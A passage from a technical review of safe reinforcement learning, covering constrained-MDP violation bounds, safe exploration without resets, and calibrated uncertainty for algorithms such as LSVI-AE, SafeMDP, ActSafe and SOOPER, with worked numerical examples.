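where ζ is the slack of the policy with the lowest expected cost. The second number is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 400 for ten steps and a slack of 0.5. With five states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent needs about 1 million episodes if small violations are acceptable and 400 million if they are not, before constants.

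The factor comes from the margin needed to guarantee safety. To be sure that the policy it returns is safe, the agent has to aim for a limit that is lower by some margin Δ. It can meet the lower limit by mixing the best policy with a strictly safe one that has slack ζ. The strictly safe policy's share is Δ/ζ, and each episode under it can lose up to H in reward, so the loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss below ε, the margin can be at most εζ/H, or 0.005 in the example. The agent must then estimate costs to within about 0.005 instead of 0.1, which is 20 times as precise and takes 400 times as much data.

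The relaxed result matches the lower bound for problems without a constraint, so when small violations are allowed, the constraint requires almost no extra data. The strict result has the same form as a lower bound for a related setting, in which the process doesn't restart and the agent can sample any state-action pair. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm is a primal-dual method that takes ζ as an input and updates its model of the transitions only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

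In the strict setting, "zero violation" refers only to the returned policy. While learning, the agent underestimates costs and can follow unsafe policies. Liu, Li and Yang measure the violation during learning as a net total, so an agent could alternate between costs of 7 and 3 for millions of episodes and still return a safe policy.

### Finding a safe policy first

Another approach confines the violations to the beginning of the run. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. Its main algorithms start from a known strictly safe policy, but one extension, CSTRL-US, has to find one first.

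During this estimation phase, the agent ignores reward and tries to reduce cost. If there are several constraints, a second learning algorithm puts more weight on those where the agent is doing worst. For each constraint, the agent adds up the limit minus the observed cost in each episode. The phase ends when the smallest of these sums exceeds a threshold proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. If the agent stays below the limit by a steady amount, the sum grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so it eventually passes the threshold. The new safe policy is a mixture that picks one of the policies from this phase at random before each episode.

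After that, the agent learns as if it had known the safe policy from the start. It combines this policy with an optimistic one so that a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost stays within the limit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the strong violation is at most H times the number of episodes in the estimation phase, and all later policies are safe. For n constraints on the total cost of an episode, the phase lasts at most order (H⁴S²A + nH²)/slack² episodes, up to logarithms. With five states, two actions, ten steps, one constraint and a slack of 2, the bounds are about 125,000 episodes and a strong violation of 1.25 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent doesn't need to know the slack, only that a strictly safe policy exists. Its returned policy approaches the best safe one at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the total number of episodes.

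The mixture is safe only in the sense that its expected cost is below the limit. Some of its policies may be unsafe, and the agent will sometimes pick one. Suppose the limit is 5. An agent that alternates between policies with costs of 7 and 3 has an average strong violation of 1 per episode. If it instead picks between them by coin toss in each episode, its strong violation is zero, because the coin toss counts as part of the policy and the expected cost is 5. This makes little difference to a patient treated in a single episode, who could get the policy with a cost of 7 either way.

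### Limits on every step

A step-wise constraint removes much of this ambiguity because it limits the expected cost of each action the agent takes. A step below the limit can't offset one above it, in the same episode or another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) prove a lower bound for an agent that knows no safe actions. For any algorithm and a long enough run, there is an environment in which the expected total violation is at least of order √(HK), where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. With ten steps per episode and 10 million episodes, this is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

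Violations of this size can arise when safe and unsafe actions are hard to tell apart. Suppose there are two actions, one 0.01 above the limit and the other 0.01 below it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The agent needs on the order of 10,000 trials to tell which action is safe. If it takes the unsafe action in half of them, the total violation is 50. If the differences are ten times smaller, the agent needs 100 times as many trials, and each unsafe action exceeds the limit by a tenth as much, so the total rises to 500.

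Wei and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-AE, explores aggressively at the start. It subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value only if even the optimistic estimate of its cost exceeds the limit. Untried actions therefore usually carry no penalty, and the agent soon learns which ones are unsafe. The penalty rate never falls and is at least k in episode k, whereas in a standard primal-dual method, safe steps lower the rate and make unsafe actions attractive again. If costs are linear in d features, the total violation is at most of order H√(dK), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on K.

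Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE for 1,000 episodes on a simulated frozen lake, a 10 × 10 grid with hazards on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. It earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the constraint, while violating the constraint much less. A primal-dual version made little progress towards the goal.

LSVI-AE assumes that every state has at least one safe action. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) requires only that some safe policy exists from the initial state. An action can then be unsafe either because its own expected cost exceeds the limit or because it may lead to a state from which the agent can't continue safely.

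Their algorithm, SVAE, works backwards from the last step of an episode. It keeps an action as a candidate if the lower confidence bound on its cost is within the limit and every next state observed so far still has a candidate action. With high probability, this never excludes a safe action. The agent then chooses the candidate with the highest optimistic value.

With high probability, the total violation is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², ignoring logarithmic factors. For five states (S), two actions (A), ten steps (H) and 10 million episodes (K), this is about 105,000. If every action above the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed gap, the first term falls to SAH/gap. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 6,000 and grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The agent can recognize an action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 after about 100 trials, which together add about 10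 to the violation. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' lower bound, which lets the gap shrink as the number of episodes grows.

Dead ends can take much longer to discover. Suppose an action has zero cost but leads, with a probability of 1%, to a state where the only available action exceeds the limit by 0.1. The agent needs about 100 visits to that state to recognize the danger, so it has to take the first action about 10,000 times. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues add up such numbers over all unsafe actions that the agent can encounter after following a safe path. They prove that for any algorithm, there are environments in which regret grows with the square root of this sum until the sum exceeds the number of episodes, even if the rewards of safe policies don't vary.

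## Do the guarantees hold with continuous states and irreversible mistakes?

Existing proofs cover continuous states or irreversible mistakes, but rarely both. Some algorithms ensure that an agent never enters a state it cannot safely leave, but most work only if the result of each action is known in advance. Others learn continuous dynamics from data, but assume that the agent is reset after every episode. For complex tasks, researchers replace the Gaussian processes used in the proofs with neural networks, and must then assume that the networks' confidence bounds are valid.

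### What episodes hide

Episodic CMDPs assume that the agent can be reset after every episode, whatever happened in it, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. This assumption fails for a real helicopter, which can't fly the next episode after a crash.

Theories of learning without resets usually assume ergodicity, which UCRL2 also needs. This means that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most physical systems aren't ergodic. An agent that assumes ergodicity and heads for the least familiar states may enter one it can never leave.

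A limit on the safety value of each state doesn't prevent irreversible mistakes. The Mars Science Laboratory rover, for example, remains stable on slopes of up to 45 degrees but can climb slopes of only about 5 degrees without slipping. If it drives down a 20-degree slope into a crater, every place it visits is within the stability limit, but it may never get out.

Other states are worse than dead ends because they make a violation unavoidable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but no action will prevent the crash. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the agent can still do from there. An agent with a mentor could ask for help before taking a risky step, but an agent without one has to check for itself that it can get back safely, or at least continue safely.

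### A way home with high probability

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it with every observation. Its exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy that, after a recall at a random time, brings the agent back to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 98%. This probability accounts for both the agent's uncertainty about the environment and chance within it.

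A single return policy has to work for all the possible environments. Suppose the way out of a valley is the left pass in half of them and the right pass in the other half, and taking the wrong pass is fatal. A way out exists in every environment, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning with the average environment can also go wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rover can climb a slope, and if it can't, every attempt will fail. In the average environment, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to reach the top eventually, even though its real chance is 80%.

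Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets their definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a maze whose paths are open or blocked depending on unknown true-or-false values. The agent has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

They therefore use a lower bound that is easier to compute. The agent plans in the average environment but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move:

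penalty = sum over next states of the average of max(0, p − P)

Here P is the probability of the next state in an environment drawn from the belief, and p is the average of P. For the slope, reaching the top contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and staying at the bottom contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. In the average environment, the agent needs an expected 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4. The lower bound on the probability of return is therefore 60%, although the true value is 80%. An agent that requires a 70% probability of return would avoid the slope unnecessarily, but it would never accept a policy that fails the requirement under its belief.

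With this bound, the agent first solves an ordinary decision problem to find the best policy for returning home. It then solves a constrained problem to find the most informative exploration policy that keeps the chance of return at or above the required probability. After every move, it repeats both steps with its current state as the new home. The required probability therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole run.

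Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. They measured how much the rover reduced the entropy of its terrain model.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so in this case caution helped it explore. A 98% safety requirement based on the average environment did as badly as no requirement. The guarantee is Bayesian, so it also depends on a correct prior.

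### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the hard computation by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know which states are safe, so it models safety with a GP, as SafeOpt does. SafeOpt can jump to any certified setting, but a rover has to drive there. The SafeMDP algorithm therefore adds a state to its safe set only if the state meets three conditions:

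- **Safe:** SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule certifies it from a state already in the set.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads there from a state in the set.
- **Returnable:** a path through certified states leads back to the set.

Suppose a rover can drop from a plateau to ledge A but cannot climb straight back up. From ledge A it can drive to ledge B, where a ramp leads back to the plateau. Even if ledge A is known to be safe, the rover has to stay on the plateau until its measurements there certify that ledge B is safe too.

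In each round, SafeMDP finds the states in the safe set whose measurement could certify more states as safe, then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of them. With high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and never gets stuck. Turchetta and colleagues also prove that SafeMDP eventually certifies every state that any algorithm could safely reach if it knew the safety values only to within ε.

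The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a correct Lipschitz constant and a safety function with a bounded RKHS norm. The agent must also be able to get from any state in the initial safe set to any other without leaving the set, so the set can be a single state if the agent can stay there.

### When the agent may skid

A rover on sand may skid and miss its target. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's conditions to random movement with known probabilities. With a finite number of states, the agent may take an action only if every state it could land in is certified and returnable. Returnable now means the agent can get back with probability 1, even if it skids on the way. This rules out a move along a ridge that has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a crater with no way out.

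This rule is too strict for continuous states with normally distributed errors, because the agent could land almost anywhere. Shinde and colleagues instead approximate the distribution of the safety value at the uncertain landing point and require that value's upper confidence bound to be within the limit. They also drop the safe-return requirement, so the agent can get stuck. For the finite case, they show how to compute the safe sets in a finite number of steps and rely on SafeMDP for the validity of the confidence bounds. They state no theorem for the algorithm as a whole.

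They compared it with a version of GoOSE that ignores random movement when planning but checks each intended state before moving there. In the finite case, the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally.

| Simulated task | GoOSE: reached goal | GoOSE: violated limit | Safe Stochastic Explorer: reached goal | Safe Stochastic Explorer: violated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
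| Finite grid, 80 trials | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous positions, 425 trials | 41.8% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Robot arm among unknown objects, 55 trials | 36.4% | 50.9% | 76.4% | 0% |

Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations with continuous positions mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters. In the third task, the arm had to push containers of unknown weight aside without tipping them too far. When the algorithm assumed slightly less randomness, it reached the goal in 81.8% of trials but violated the limit in 3.6%.

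### How far the safe region can grow

Yang and colleagues analyze an agent whose environment has no randomness but who doesn't know where its actions lead. Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. They call the model well-calibrated if the true next state is always in this set.

The agent may act only within a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs. Every state in the zone must satisfy the constraint, and every possible next state must have at least one action that is also in the zone. The agent doesn't have to be able to return home, but it always has a safe action. For the car in front of the wall, no action is in the zone.

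A more accurate model allows a larger zone, where the agent can collect more data to improve the model. The SEE algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone and using the new data to rule out as many transitions as possible. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm reaches an equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, where neither the zone nor the model can improve. They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce the model's uncertainty outside it, which requires some form of continuity.

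The proof assumes a well-calibrated initial model, a non-empty initial zone and a Lipschitz constant that is not too low. It also assumes that the agent can start a run in any state but cannot stop one to avoid a violation. Even at the equilibrium, the zone may be smaller than the largest one possible with perfect knowledge. Ruling out every impossible transition is also NP-hard, so the practical algorithm removes only those a simpler test can exclude.

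In simulations, SEE had no violations. It found 95.8% of the largest possible zone for a steered vehicle but only 52% for a pendulum. In a third task, in which the agent controlled a point's acceleration, the result depended on the assumed Lipschitz constant. SEE found the whole zone with the correct value of 1.73 and with 1.90, but stopped at 1.08% with 2.00.

The grid of whole-number states probably explains the jump. If the agent knows where one action leads, a constant of 1.90 leaves nine possible next states for a state-action pair one unit away, while a constant of 2.00 leaves 13. The initial model already limited most pairs to 13 next states, so with the higher constant the agent learned almost nothing about its surroundings.

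### Learning continuous dynamics

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, and the robot may not know how its actions change them. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, write the next state as f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. From data, the agent computes a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each component j of the next state. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

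|f_j(s, a) − μ_j(s, a)| ≤ βσ_j(s, a)

for every state, action, component and episode at once. All functions within these bounds form the set of plausible models. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any of them. The agent may use a policy only if this cost is within the limit.

ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies that lead through the most uncertain states and actions, ignoring the task's reward. This shrinks the set of plausible models and makes more policies safe. It then chooses the safe policy with the highest reward. Its theorem assumes that

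- the true dynamics and the cost have finite Lipschitz constants, and all policies are continuous
- the noise is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere
- the agent knows at least one safe policy
- each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm of at most B.

Under the last assumption, a GP with a suitable β is calibrated. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the limit. After enough exploration, the final policy is within ε of the best policy the agent can safely reach. The required number of exploratory episodes grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. For 100 steps and ε = 0.1, this factor alone is 10¹⁴.

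As and colleagues tested ActSafe with GPs on a simulated pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did. ActSafe's final policies earned less reward than those of the unsafe methods.

### Switching to a safe policy in time

ActSafe's theorem doesn't limit the reward lost during exploration. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, bound this loss too. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data, which they call the policy prior. During an episode it follows a more ambitious policy and checks before each action whether

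cost so far + pessimistic future cost < limit

The future cost is that of taking the proposed action and following the prior from then on. If the check fails, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the limit is 5 and the agent has incurred a cost of 2. It proposes a shortcut, and the pessimistic cost of taking it and then following the prior is 2.5, for a total of 4.5, so the agent takes the shortcut. One step later, the cost so far is 2.4 and the pessimistic future cost of the next proposal is 2.8. The total of 5.2 exceeds the limit, so the agent switches to the prior. The switch comes in time because the previous check already covered its cost, at least in expectation.

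Finding the worst plausible model is too hard, so SOOPER uses the model's average prediction and adds a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step:

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

Here γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state components, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the larger of the bounds on the per-step cost and the kernel. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step then adds 594 to the discounted cost, although the true cost cannot exceed 100. With the proof's constants, the agent would therefore follow the prior until its model was extremely accurate.

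SOOPER trains the ambitious policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages it to collect data that will make more policies safe.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit. Regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^3.5 √N, where Γ is the information gain. For Γ = 20 and 10,000 episodes, the regret bound is about 358 per episode, ignoring constants, so it becomes informative only in much longer runs.

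The theorems use ActSafe's assumptions about noise and smoothness, with known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost. The prior must satisfy the constraint under every model plausible at the start. Its expected future cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. That best policy must stay strictly below the limit. The agent still gets a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues do not cover learning from a single run without resets, which they leave to future work.

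### Calibration with neural networks

GPs become impractical with camera images or very large datasets, so both algorithms also have versions that train several neural networks on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. The safety argument still works if the bounds are calibrated, but the RKHS assumption no longer ensures that they are. For example, five networks trained only on data from a car braking on dry roads may all predict a stopping distance of about 20 metres on a wet road, where the car may need 35 metres. Because the predictions are similar, the estimated uncertainty is low even though they are wrong.

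A network with random initial weights also contains no information about danger. In the image-based experiments, As and colleagues therefore let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before safety counted. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, but safe exploration is supposed to prevent exactly the violations that occur in this period. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than earlier methods, but it still had one violation across three tasks with rare rewards.

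SOOPER needs no such period because it starts with a prior policy that is already cautious. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy, and it kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning in all five. It also did so in a task with camera images and in one where the prior policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps.

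They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit. These results suggest that the networks' uncertainty estimates were good enough for these tasks, but they don't show how often the bounds would fail on another machine.

Developers can recalibrate a network by comparing its predictions with new measurements and widening the bounds where necessary. But the proofs need valid bounds for actions the agent has not yet tried, and a safe agent can take measurements only where it is allowed to go.

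Calibration is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Yang and colleagues note that a model can miss the true next state and still keep the agent safe if the worst state it predicts is at least as dangerous as the true one. The agent can't check this directly because it doesn't know the true dynamics.
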